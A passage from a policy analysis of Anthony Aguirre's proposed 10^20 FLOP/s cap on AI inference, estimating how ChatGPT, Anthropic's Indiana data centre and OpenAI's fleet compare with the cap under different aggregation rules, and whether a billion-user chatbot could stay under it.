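At 100 billion active parameters, the known work in the table could account for anywhere from a seventh to all of the arithmetic that OpenAI's inference hardware did. In the middle of both ranges, the hardware did about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as that work required.

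A smaller model would widen the gap. If OpenAI's text models averaged 20 billion active parameters, text would take a fifth as much arithmetic, and the hardware would perform roughly 3 to 35 times the arithmetic that the known work requires. So either OpenAI's models are fairly large, its users send much longer requests than the published message counts suggest, or its chips are less busy than DeepSeek's.

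Low utilisation alone could account for the middle estimate. If OpenAI's chips achieved 6 per cent of their 16-bit peak instead of 14, the remainder would disappear. Delays in putting new chips to work probably explain less. OpenAI's fleet grew by about 13 per cent a month in 2025, so a month's delay would leave about an eighth of it unused. The assumption that half of the fleet served customers could also be wrong. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing ChatGPT's token count and the size of its models.

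### Peak capacity or achieved rate?

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would affect OpenAI much more if it limited peak hardware capacity than if it limited the rate of computation achieved in practice. At the end of 2025, the peak capacity of OpenAI's inference hardware was 8.6 times the cap at 16-bit precision and 17 times at 8-bit. The rate the hardware actually achieved was probably between 0.9 and 1.7 times the cap.

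Peak capacity is much easier to verify than the achieved rate. An inspector can count chips, look up their specifications and compare the result with sales records and electricity use. A cap on peak capacity also limits what a company could do with its hardware at short notice. DeepSeek switches servers from answering customers to training every night, and training can achieve several times as many operations per second on the same chips. A cap on the achieved rate would allow a company to own far more hardware than it normally used, and inspectors would have to notice quickly if it began to run that hardware harder.

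The drawback of a cap on peak capacity is that it would give companies a reason to cut their standby capacity and to buy different chips. The Skymizer HTX-301, which Yuan and Long recommend, has about eight times the memory speed of an H100 per unit of 16-bit peak arithmetic. Because memory speed limits how fast a chatbot can write, a service using such chips could write several times as much text under the same cap, though it would read long prompts more slowly.

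The achieved rate is closer to what Aguirre proposes to limit, but it has to be metered. A company could calculate it by multiplying the tokens it processes by the operations each one takes, and an inspector could check the records by rerunning a random sample of requests to see whether the results match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that this check would take little computing power. For OpenRouter, which handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, it would take about three server processors and a hundred-thousandth of the service's own computation in the paper's main scenario, and about 275 processors in the most demanding one. The check can show that the declared model produced the declared output, but inspectors would need other evidence that the company had declared all its computation.

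A meter also needs an averaging period, since DeepSeek used 23 per cent more servers at its busiest than on average.

Either kind of cap needs a rule for how to count operations in different number formats. The GB200 rack in Epoch AI's model has a peak of 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 3.6 × 10^17 at 8 bits and 7.2 × 10^17 at 4 bits. Its achieved rate is 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s if every operation counts equally, but 5.8 × 10^16 if a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore allow about 140 of these racks if it limited their 4-bit peak, and more than 1,700 if it limited their achieved rate in 16-bit equivalents.

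## What happens to these services under each way of adding up computation?

A ChatGPT conversation uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s while the model writes, which is one five-millionth of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. All of OpenAI's chips together had a peak capacity of about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, or 17 times the cap. Whether the service exceeds the cap therefore depends on the aggregation rule, which defines the computation a regulator adds together before comparing the total with the cap. The regulator could apply the cap separately to each conversation, each running copy of a model, each data centre, each model across all its hardware, or each company.

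### One conversation

A session is one user's conversation or task with a model. While the model writes, the session's rate is the writing speed multiplied by the operations per token. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, gives speeds of 83 tokens a second for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 to 79 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 79 to 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The ranges cover different settings for how long the model reasons. At a round 100 tokens a second and 100 billion active parameters, a session runs at:

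100 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The three companies don't disclose how many parameters these models activate, but the names of two other models on the list include that number. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B activates 95 billion parameters and writes 40 tokens a second, which takes 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. K2 Horizon 375B A23B activates 23 billion and writes 681 tokens a second, which takes 3.1 × 10^13. The smaller model uses four times as much computation per second because it writes 17 times as fast. Speculative decoding would raise both figures somewhat.

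A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^20 FLOP/s by generating text alone only if it produced 500 million tokens a second for one user. All of Google's products and business customers together used 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026.

A session's compute rate rises sharply when the model reads a long document, because the model processes many tokens in parallel. Reading a 100,000-token document takes at least 2 × 10^16 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters, so a model that reads it in two seconds runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. If the model then spends ten seconds writing a 1,000-token reply, the average over the twelve seconds is 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

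A session's compute rate could be higher in short bursts. If a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips dropped all its other work and ran at its 4-bit peak of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, it could process the document in less than 0.03 seconds. During that time the session would exceed 10^17 FLOP/s, the licensing threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten list for *A Narrow Path*, so a rule for sessions would need to average over at least a few seconds. Even this burst would be only about 1/140 of Aguirre's cap.

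### One copy of a model

A model copy is one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips, and it serves many sessions at once. For a large mixture-of-experts model, that group is often a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis explains that the rack's internal network lets a provider spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower connections between racks.

The rack's peak is 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, half of Nvidia's advertised figure, which assumes that the chips skip zeros. One copy is therefore above the 10^17 licensing threshold but below Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18. About 560 such racks would reach 10^20.

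Newer hardware is raising the capacity of a single copy. The Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia says is in full production, also has 72 chips. Its peak is 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 1.26 × 10^18 at 8 bits and 2.5 × 10^18 at 4 bits, without skipping zeros. A copy that fills one of these racks would pass the reporting level if the regulator counted 8-bit or 4-bit operations, but even at 4 bits it would reach only one-fortieth of the cap.

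Smaller copies stay under every threshold. A server with eight H100s has a peak of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, about a thirteenth of 10^17. The groups of 144 H800s that DeepSeek uses to generate text reach 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so they would need a licence if *A Narrow Path*'s threshold applied to each copy.

A rule that adds up computation separately for each copy of a model would combine the conversations of hundreds or thousands of users, but not of a billion. In an idealised calculation by Epoch AI, the total text output of a Blackwell rack running Kimi K2.6 stops rising once about 870 people share it, if each has an input of 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the number falls to 130, because attention takes up more of the chips' time.

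The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one copy of a model. Some providers read each prompt on one group of chips and write the reply on another, and each group has the weights in its memory. Counting the two groups as one copy gives a higher compute rate per copy than counting them separately.

### One data centre

The largest AI data centre is Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, part of an Amazon programme called Project Rainier. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the site at about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment in November, compared with about 946 for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and about 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

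Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site had 471,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and 818,000 by October 2026. If its chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, its peak rose from 4.7 × 10^20 to 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and from 9.3 × 10^20 to 1.6 × 10^21 at 8 bits. The October 2026 peak of this site alone is 8 to 16 times Aguirre's cap.

Epoch AI bases the estimate on satellite images, permits and public statements. In October 2025, for example, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there. The evidence is weaker for the two newest buildings. Epoch AI inferred that they were operating based on how long earlier buildings took to start up after their roofs were finished. Without those two buildings, the site has 686,000 H100-equivalents, or 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

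Individual data centres reached the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s before Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. According to Epoch AI, Google's Papillion site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, enough to exceed the cap at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. Colossus 1 had 100,000 in September, almost exactly the number needed at 16-bit precision, and 200,000 by February 2025. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

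The result also depends on whether a data centre is defined as a building or a whole site. The Indiana site, the world's largest AI data centre, has 18 operating buildings. The first 16 average about 43,000 H100-equivalents each, or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 8.5 × 10^19 at 8 bits, both below the cap. The two newest average 66,000, which is below the cap at 16 bits and above it at 8. A limit on each building would therefore permit most or all of a site that the same limit, applied to the whole site, would prohibit. A regulator could avoid this problem by counting all the chips on one fast network together. The revoked US executive order similarly used networking speed in its reporting rule.

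The site's achieved rate is closer to the cap than its peak rate is. If the whole site served users at 10 to 20 per cent of its 16-bit peak, it would run at between 8 × 10^19 and 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving Claude users. If the Indiana site split its work the same way, serving users there would take at most about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The largest AI site in the world could then comply with a limit on achieved inference, though not with one on peak capacity.

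New chips also let much smaller sites reach the cap. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips, with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits. At that ratio, a site would need about 63 megawatts to reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 14 megawatts at 8 bits. A site with H100s would need about 100 megawatts at 16 bits.

### One model on all its hardware

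*Keep the Future Human* applies the cap to a model in its tiers of regulation, which suggests adding up the computation everywhere that model runs. Generating ChatGPT's text takes between 2 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, most likely about 10^19. If a single model wrote all of it, that model would probably run at about a tenth of the cap. But if ChatGPT used between a fifth and all of OpenAI's inference chips at the end of 2025, the chips it used had a peak 16-bit capacity of 1.7 to 8.6 times the cap.

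A single model that did all of Google's AI work in May 2026, including for Search and business customers, would exceed the cap if it had more than about 42 billion active parameters and reused no text from a cache.

In practice these services use several models, and a developer could argue that each has its own limit. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, most of them at several levels of reasoning. A service running at 10^20 FLOP/s and split equally among four models would need only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s for each. Aguirre's accounting rules partly address this problem for training. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), the small model's total includes the training of both. The appendixes contain no similar rule requiring the two models to share an inference limit.

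If computation is added up by model, the total for one of DeepSeek's open-weight models would include use by thousands of unrelated operators, because anyone can download the model and run it. None of them could know how close the total was to the cap, and DeepSeek could not switch off their chips.

The highest tier may not apply to a chatbot that takes no actions without close human involvement, however many people use it. The tier covers "any model that also exceeds" 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference, and "also" may mean that a model must first meet the description of the preceding tier, which is for models that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay's separate limit on the compute rate of model outputs has no such condition, so it would still apply to the chatbot.

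### One company

Under the broadest rule, a regulator would count all of a company's computation, including research and training. OpenAI's peak capacity was above the cap at the end of 2025, and its achieved rate probably was too. The half of the fleet that served customers achieved 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Training usually reaches 30 to 50 per cent of peak, so the other half would have achieved 2.6 to 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s if researchers kept it busy. The total would then be 3.4 to 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about three to six times the cap.

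This rule would stop a company from dividing its work among several models or buildings to stay below a limit, but the regulator would have to decide which company's total each chip counts towards. The Indiana site could count towards Amazon's total as the owner or Anthropic's as the user. If it counted towards both, the regulator would count the same computation twice.

### The rules compared

The table shows each rate divided by each threshold, so a figure above 1 means the rate exceeds the threshold. Peak rates are at 16-bit precision. The Indiana site's figures are for October 2026. ChatGPT's achieved rate is for autumn 2026, and its peak rate and the company figures are for the end of 2025.

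| What the regulator adds together | Measure | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^17 | With 10^18 | With 10^19 | With 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, writing | Achieved | 2 × 10^13 | 1/5,000 | 1/50,000 | 1/500,000 | 1/5,000,000 |
| One session, reading a long document | Achieved | 10^16 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| One model copy on a Blackwell rack | Peak | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1.8 | 1/6 | 1/56 | 1/560 |
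| One data centre (Indiana), if it only served users | Achieved | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^20 | 800 to 1,600 | 80 to 160 | 8 to 16 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| One data centre (Indiana) | Peak | 8.1 × 10^20 | 8,100 | 810 | 81 | 8.1 |
| One model, if it wrote all of ChatGPT's text | Achieved | About 10^19 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| One model, if it ran all of ChatGPT | Peak | 1.7 to 8.6 × 10^20 | 1,700 to 8,600 | 170 to 860 | 17 to 86 | 1.7 to 8.6 |
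| One company (OpenAI) | Achieved | 3.4 to 6.0 × 10^20 | 3,400 to 6,000 | 340 to 600 | 34 to 60 | 3.4 to 6.0 |
| One company (OpenAI) | Peak | 1.7 × 10^21 | 17,000 | 1,700 | 170 | 17 |

The result is about 85 million times larger if the rule counts OpenAI's whole fleet rather than one session. By comparison, the highest estimate for ChatGPT's text is 50 times the lowest. No plausible error in estimating model size or message length could bring a conversation up to Aguirre's cap or OpenAI's peak capacity down to it.

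Better estimates would change the result mainly for achieved rates in the middle of the table. If the prohibition listed for *A Narrow Path* applies to a whole service, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether ChatGPT's text inference exceeds it, because the rate is so close to the 10^19 FLOP/s threshold. The Indiana site is similarly close to 10^20 FLOP/s.

### What Aguirre's definition adds together

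Aguirre defines the inference compute rate for "a series of outputs" as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. The definition doesn't specify which outputs belong to the same series, and that choice can change the result a millionfold.

Suppose that each ChatGPT reply takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, enough for 2,000 tokens at 100 billion active parameters, and that replies within a conversation arrive 20 seconds apart. ChatGPT as a whole sends about 50,000 replies a second, or one every 20 microseconds. The same formula then gives two results:

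- **One conversation:** 4 × 10^14 FLOP ÷ 20 seconds = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s
- **The whole service:** 4 × 10^14 FLOP ÷ 0.00002 seconds = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The results differ by a factor of a million because a million conversations are in progress at once. With 10,000 tokens per message, the second figure would rise to 10^20 and reach the cap.

Aguirre's exact wording fits a single conversation better than a whole service. Aguirre first describes the rate as the change in "Output Compute" from one output to the next, where Output Compute is all the computation behind an output, including the model's training. Each new token in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, so its total includes theirs, and the difference is the small amount of computation for the new token. Replies to two different users don't depend on each other. Each total includes the same training and about 4 × 10^14 FLOP for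 the reply itself, so the difference is roughly zero, however busy the service is.

If a service switched a conversation from a small model to a much larger one, this formula would add the larger model's training compute to the total. The rate could then appear to jump by 10^26 FLOP/s or more for a second. Aguirre presumably doesn't intend this, since he also describes the rate as "the compute used to produce the next output". A legal text would have to exclude training explicitly.

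The rule for which computations count toward an output also favours counting conversations separately. It includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, a set Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. For a chatbot's reply, that includes the earlier conversation, the company's standing instructions and any text that another AI system wrote, unless a person has significantly changed it. It leaves out another user's conversation that isn't in the model's input for the reply.

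The same test can greatly increase the computation counted for one session. If a service makes 1,000 attempts at an answer in parallel and software picks the best, all 1,000 count, because a change in any of them could change the choice. Generating them at 100 tokens a second each would take 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Agents that exchange results would also count together.

Aguirre then approximates the inference compute rate of a single neural network running at a steady rate as the "total speed of computation cluster performing the inference", which gives a very different answer. This works reasonably well when one task occupies the whole cluster, although the cluster's peak speed would overstate the rate it achieves.

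The approximation fails when many people share the cluster. In Epoch AI's model, a Blackwell rack running Kimi K2.6 achieves 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. One person who receives 100 tokens a second from that model uses 6.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the approximation overstates the session's rate by a factor of about 36,000. It also doesn't specify whether the cluster is a rack, a building or a whole site.

### The case for counting each conversation

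In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for limiting speed partly because people cannot supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times the reader's speed. A million people who each receive replies at 100 tokens a second don't face that problem, and adding a million more users doesn't make any conversation harder to follow.

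The reporting rules also suggest that computation should not be added up across a whole service. In their final form, they would attach certified figures for total computation and speed to each model output, and such figures describe the work behind one reply much more naturally than the load on a global service. The essay also describes an AI system as made up of "connected neural networks and other software", and separate copies of a model that exchange no data are not connected in any obvious sense.

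The level of the training cap is perhaps better evidence of what Aguirre intended. According to a footnote, 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train an AI system at the time. If the rate cap applied to a company's total hardware capacity, it would have been below what OpenAI already used to serve customers, which had a peak of about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. Aguirre would then have set the training cap higher than any existing training run but the rate cap lower than the capacity already serving the industry's best-known product, without mentioning the difference.

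But a limit on conversations is hard to check from outside. Inspectors can use satellite images and electricity bills to work out how many chips a company runs, but not whether those chips are answering a million people or working on one problem. They would need access to the company's software or records to learn that.

### The case for counting the whole cluster

Aguirre wants limits that are "as unambiguous as possible", and counting chips is less ambiguous than counting conversations. His proposed enforcement also targets hardware. For example, a fixed list of permitted connections for each chip would restrict how many chips can work together, whatever they compute. The permission system for clusters that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would also apply even if a cluster serves thousands of separate users.

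The causal test could also support a broader count. Aguirre says that regulators should assume two computations are linked unless there is a clear reason to believe they are independent. Users who share a rack can affect each other's results, because chips round slightly and the rounding can depend on how many other tokens they are processing at the same moment. Occasionally this changes which token the model picks. Under a very strict reading, one user's conversation could therefore belong to the causal graph of a stranger's.

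Like a cap on peak capacity, counting the cluster would also limit what its owner could do with it later, such as moving all the chips to a single large task. Aguirre worries about fast individual AI systems, but also warns that superintelligent systems could form collectives larger and more effective than any group of people. Unlike a limit on conversations, a limit on the cluster would apply even before the separate copies running on it began to work together.

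The main drawback of this reading is that a service could exceed the limit just by gaining users. A chatbot that doubled its users would need roughly twice the hardware, although its model would be no more capable and each conversation no faster. The limit would prohibit a harmless service with a billion users while allowing a dangerous system that ran on slightly less hardware.

Aguirre's assumption about links between computations could support a compromise in which a regulator counts the whole cluster by default, but counts conversations separately if the operator shows that no user's text or results reach another user's session. The rule would have to ignore the effects of rounding, since otherwise conversations that shared a chip could never count as independent. It would also have to count conversations together if the service carried information from one to the next, for example by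 remembering what the user had said before.

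## Could a chatbot for a billion people run below the cap?

A chatbot for a billion people could run on hardware with a peak capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s if it mostly gave short answers or used a fairly small model. The same hardware could not give everyone long, reasoned answers from a large model. It could complete about 100 million large agent tasks a day if nearly all of their text came from a cache, but only about 4 million without caching.

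These results assume the strictest reading of Aguirre's cap for a single service, in which a regulator counts the peak capacity of all the hardware that serves it. ChatGPT would have broken that rule at the end of 2025, when its chips had between 1.7 and 8.6 times the permitted capacity at 16-bit precision. To comply, OpenAI would have had to remove about 40 to 90 per cent of those chips from the service.

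### What fits under the cap

The number of messages that a capped service can answer is:

messages per day = 86,400 × cap × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters × new tokens per message)

At 10 per cent utilisation, hardware with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^19 FLOP/s of model arithmetic, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A plain reply of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP if the model has 100 billion active parameters, so the hardware could answer 8.6 billion messages a day. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025 and probably about 4.3 billion in autumn 2026.

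For a billion users, that is 8.6 messages per person per day, or 60 a week. ChatGPT's users averaged 25 a week in mid-2025. The hardware would be about 101,000 H100s, or one for every 9,900 people.

The table repeats the calculation for heavier work and for the lower prohibition of 10^19 FLOP/s listed for *A Narrow Path*. It assumes 100 billion active parameters, 10 per cent utilisation and a billion users.

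| Work | FLOP each | Total per day, 10^20 cap | Per user, 10^20 cap | Per user, 10^19 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message, 500 tokens | 10^14 | 8.6 billion | 60 a week | 6 a week |
| Reasoned answer, 5,000 tokens | 10^15 | 860 million | 6 a week | One every 12 days |
| Agent task, 1 million tokens, 96% cached | 8 × 10^15 | 108 million | One every 9 days | One every 3 months |
| Agent task, 1 million tokens, no caching | 2 × 10^17 | 4.3 million | One every 8 months | One every 6 years |

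If each person sent 25 messages a week, the service could stay under the 10^20 cap by giving reasoned answers to about four of them and plain answers to the rest.

The results for agents depend heavily on caching. The 96 per cent comes from Zeke Hausfather's records of his coding agent, which mostly reread text it had already processed. Both agent rows are probably optimistic, because long inputs fill the chips' memory and lower utilisation.

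The cap would support far fewer people if they used agents at work all day. Meta's employees reportedly use an average of more than 20 million tokens each per day. If 80 per cent of the input came from a cache and there were 25 input tokens for each output token, the capped hardware could supply only about 800,000 people at that rate. OpenAI's agents for coding and office work had about 35 million weekly users in September 2026. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI converts that into about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, roughly five times the average output for Meta's staff.

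Images would also take up a large part of the allowance. ChatGPT users make 210 million images a day. At 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP each, these would need 58 per cent of the permitted hardware if it ran at 10 per cent utilisation. Image generators can probably use chips more fully than text models do, and at 40 per cent utilisation the images would need only about a seventh.

### Utilisation, model size and number format

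The next table changes one assumption at a time under the 10^20 cap. For comparison, ChatGPT users averaged 25 messages a week in mid-2025, or 3.6 a day.

| Assumption changed | Plain messages per user per day | Or reasoned answers per user per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6 |
| 5% utilisation | 4.3 | 3 |
| 20% utilisation | 17 | 12 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 86 | 60 |
| 20 billion active parameters | 43 | 30 |
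| 800 billion active parameters | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Regulator counts 8-bit peak | 4.3 | 3 |

Plain messages fit below the cap in every case except the 800-billion-parameter model, a size one commenter guessed for the largest models in preparation in 2026. Reasoned answers to all 25 weekly messages fit only with the two small models.

Utilisation matters less than model size because its plausible range is smaller. DeepSeek achieved 21 per cent of its chips' 16-bit peak, counting only the servers in use each hour. A cap on peak capacity would count all the servers DeepSeek needed for its busiest hour, which lowers utilisation to 17 per cent.

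Counting 8-bit operations halves the number of H100s a provider may use. The choice of number format matters even more for newer chips that can also compute at 4 bits.

Real ChatGPT messages probably require more than 500 tokens. At 4.3 billion messages a day and 10 per cent utilisation, the cap allows 2 × 10^14 FLOP per message. That is enough for 1,000 new tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, or 5,000 from one with 20 billion. If the average message takes 2,000 new tokens, ChatGPT's text would fit under the cap only if its models averaged no more than 50 billion active parameters. At 10,000 new tokens, the limit would be 10 billion.

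The 10^19 cap would leave a tenth as much compute. A service could still stay under it by giving plain replies from a 20-billion-parameter model at 20 per cent utilisation, which would allow 8.6 messages per user per day. It would have little compute left for reasoning, long documents or images.

### Smaller models

Switching to a smaller model would save the most computation, and OpenAI already uses one for most of its audience. In August 2026 it made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three, the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). It kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Since 7 October, free users have had GPT-6 Luna and paying users GPT-6 Sol, according to 凤凰网科技's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026).

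OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-6 Luna, but the model's price suggests that it is small. Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens, an eighth of the price of Kimi K2.6. Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot probably sells it close to cost. Unless OpenAI sells Luna at a loss or runs it far more efficiently than Moonshot runs Kimi, Luna has well under 32 billion active parameters. Free text chat on ChatGPT could therefore already fit under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

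The loss of accuracy appears modest for ordinary questions. OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62 per cent fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, the older model it replaced, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68 per cent fewer. Luna therefore gave about a fifth more faulty responses than Sol. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and has an interest in showing that its cheap model is good.

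Small models have also been catching up quickly with older large ones. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna matches leading models from a year earlier at about 6 per cent of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found a shorter delay, with the cheapest tier matching the previous quarter's flagship on most benchmarks of agentic and professional work. With more reasoning, GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's factuality test at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

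Users would mainly lose quality on difficult work. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are both less capable than the flagship, GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists Astra at a hundred times Luna's price per token. The computation per token may differ by much less, since prices also reflect profit and how fully the chips are used. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of its price, so a provider might find a compromise between Astra and Luna.

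Many small models are trained on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. Aguirre observes that inference costs were already driving this in 2025. Distillation would help a provider meet the rate cap but not the separate limit of 10^27 FLOP on total computation, because his rules add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. If the limits kept companies from training new flagship models, their small models might improve more slowly than they have so far.

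### Shorter reasoning

A provider could also ration hidden reasoning, which would save much of the computation and still allow plain chat. ChatGPT's free version already answers quickly by default and has a "Think" button for harder questions. Paying users have a slider that sets how long the model reasons.

The best evidence of what users lose from less reasoning comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Most users kept the medium default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. But users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

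Anthropic also instructed the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Another change was meant to save computation by deleting old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and could increase computation by preventing it from reusing cached text.

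According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), some users suspected that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to control costs or free up chips for other models. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing capacity caused the change in effort. These complaints came from people doing demanding work, and someone asking for a recipe would probably lose less.

### Better use of the same chips

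Improving utilisation, or getting more output from existing hardware, would affect users the least. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewriting the low-level programs that run on the company's chips cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and that a better draft model for speculative decoding made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If both gains applied in full across the service and their effects multiplied, the same chips could answer about 1.4 times as many messages. OpenAI also reports large savings from distributing requests more evenly, but gives no figure.

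Another technique, chunked prefill, uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. While the chips wait for data to write one group of replies, they start processing the next group's prompts. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a Blackwell rack, this raises output by about two-thirds when 870 people share the rack. Real racks produce less than this model predicts. To match benchmark results, Epoch AI had to assume that chips achieved 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, a figure that includes communication delays between chips.

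Such improvements help a provider comply only if the regulator counts hardware at peak capacity. If the regulator instead measured the compute rate the hardware actually achieved, filling idle time would bring the service closer to the cap.

Spreading demand over the day would also help. DeepSeek's hardware could have answered about 22 per cent more messages if demand had been perfectly even. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and offered incentives for use at other times. A chatbot could also delay image generation and long agent tasks until night, though users would have to wait for the results.

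Generating replies more slowly would save much more compute. In SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, it raised a chip's total output as much as ninefold. Most people would barely notice the delay in a short written answer, but they would notice it when a model reasoned for thousands of tokens before replying.

Providers have reasons to make all these changes even without a cap. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected demand for tokens to outgrow the supply of chips, which would move everyday users to smaller models and reserve the largest for work such as coding. Because small models were improving so quickly, it did not expect those users to end up with worse models than they already had. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" if AI stays within his limits.

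### How long would a fixed number last?

For plain chat, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could last for years. ChatGPT's estimated daily messages grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. At that pace, a service with 100 billion active parameters would reach the cap around mid-2028, at 8.6 billion messages a day. This assumes that growth comes mainly from new users. OpenAI found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after joining, which suggests that rising use per person could add to it.

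Better algorithms could more than offset the growth of a chatbot's audience. The computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation per message fell as quickly, a plain chat service would use less of its allowance every year.

The number of tokens is growing much faster than the number of messages. Epoch AI estimates that the tokens processed by all providers increase about tenfold a year. If a chatbot's tokens grew that fast while the computation per token fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, its total computation would quadruple annually. A service that started at half the cap would reach it in six months. The tenfold growth includes business customers and coding agents, so a chatbot used mainly for conversation would probably take longer. Efficiency gains also cause some of the growth, because people find more uses for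 AI when it gets cheaper.

Token prices can fall faster than the computation needed per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or nearly fourfold each year. Part of such a drop can come from cheaper chips or lower profits, which don't reduce the number of operations. A provider under a rate cap would benefit only from models that need fewer operations or chips that spend less time idle.

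Aguirre's proposed limit would start at 10^20 FLOP/s and be "adjustable as appropriate", and he expects that better algorithms may require a tighter one. If the regulator had lowered it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s by December 2026 to match such improvements, a chatbot whose computation per message had fallen equally fast could still answer 8.6 billion messages a day at the original quality. But it could not use the efficiency gains to serve more people, run a better model or reason for longer.

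Aguirre also expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade as hardware gets cheaper. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, enough chips to reach 10^20 FLOP/s cost roughly $3.1 billion, which only large companies and governments could afford. He cites a study in which the cost of a given AI performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. If hardware prices fell at that rate, the same capacity would cost about $530 million in 2030, and regulators would have many more potential owners to watch.

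A lower cap would make this problem worse because it would apply to smaller and cheaper clusters. Aguirre acknowledges that the system could eventually cover individual chips and overlap with consumer hardware. He also accepts that the amount of computation might become largely irrelevant to risk, in which case governments would need rules based on what AI systems can do. In his plan, the caps give governments time to develop those rules.

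## Would a cap that spares chatbots still restrain large groups of AI agents?

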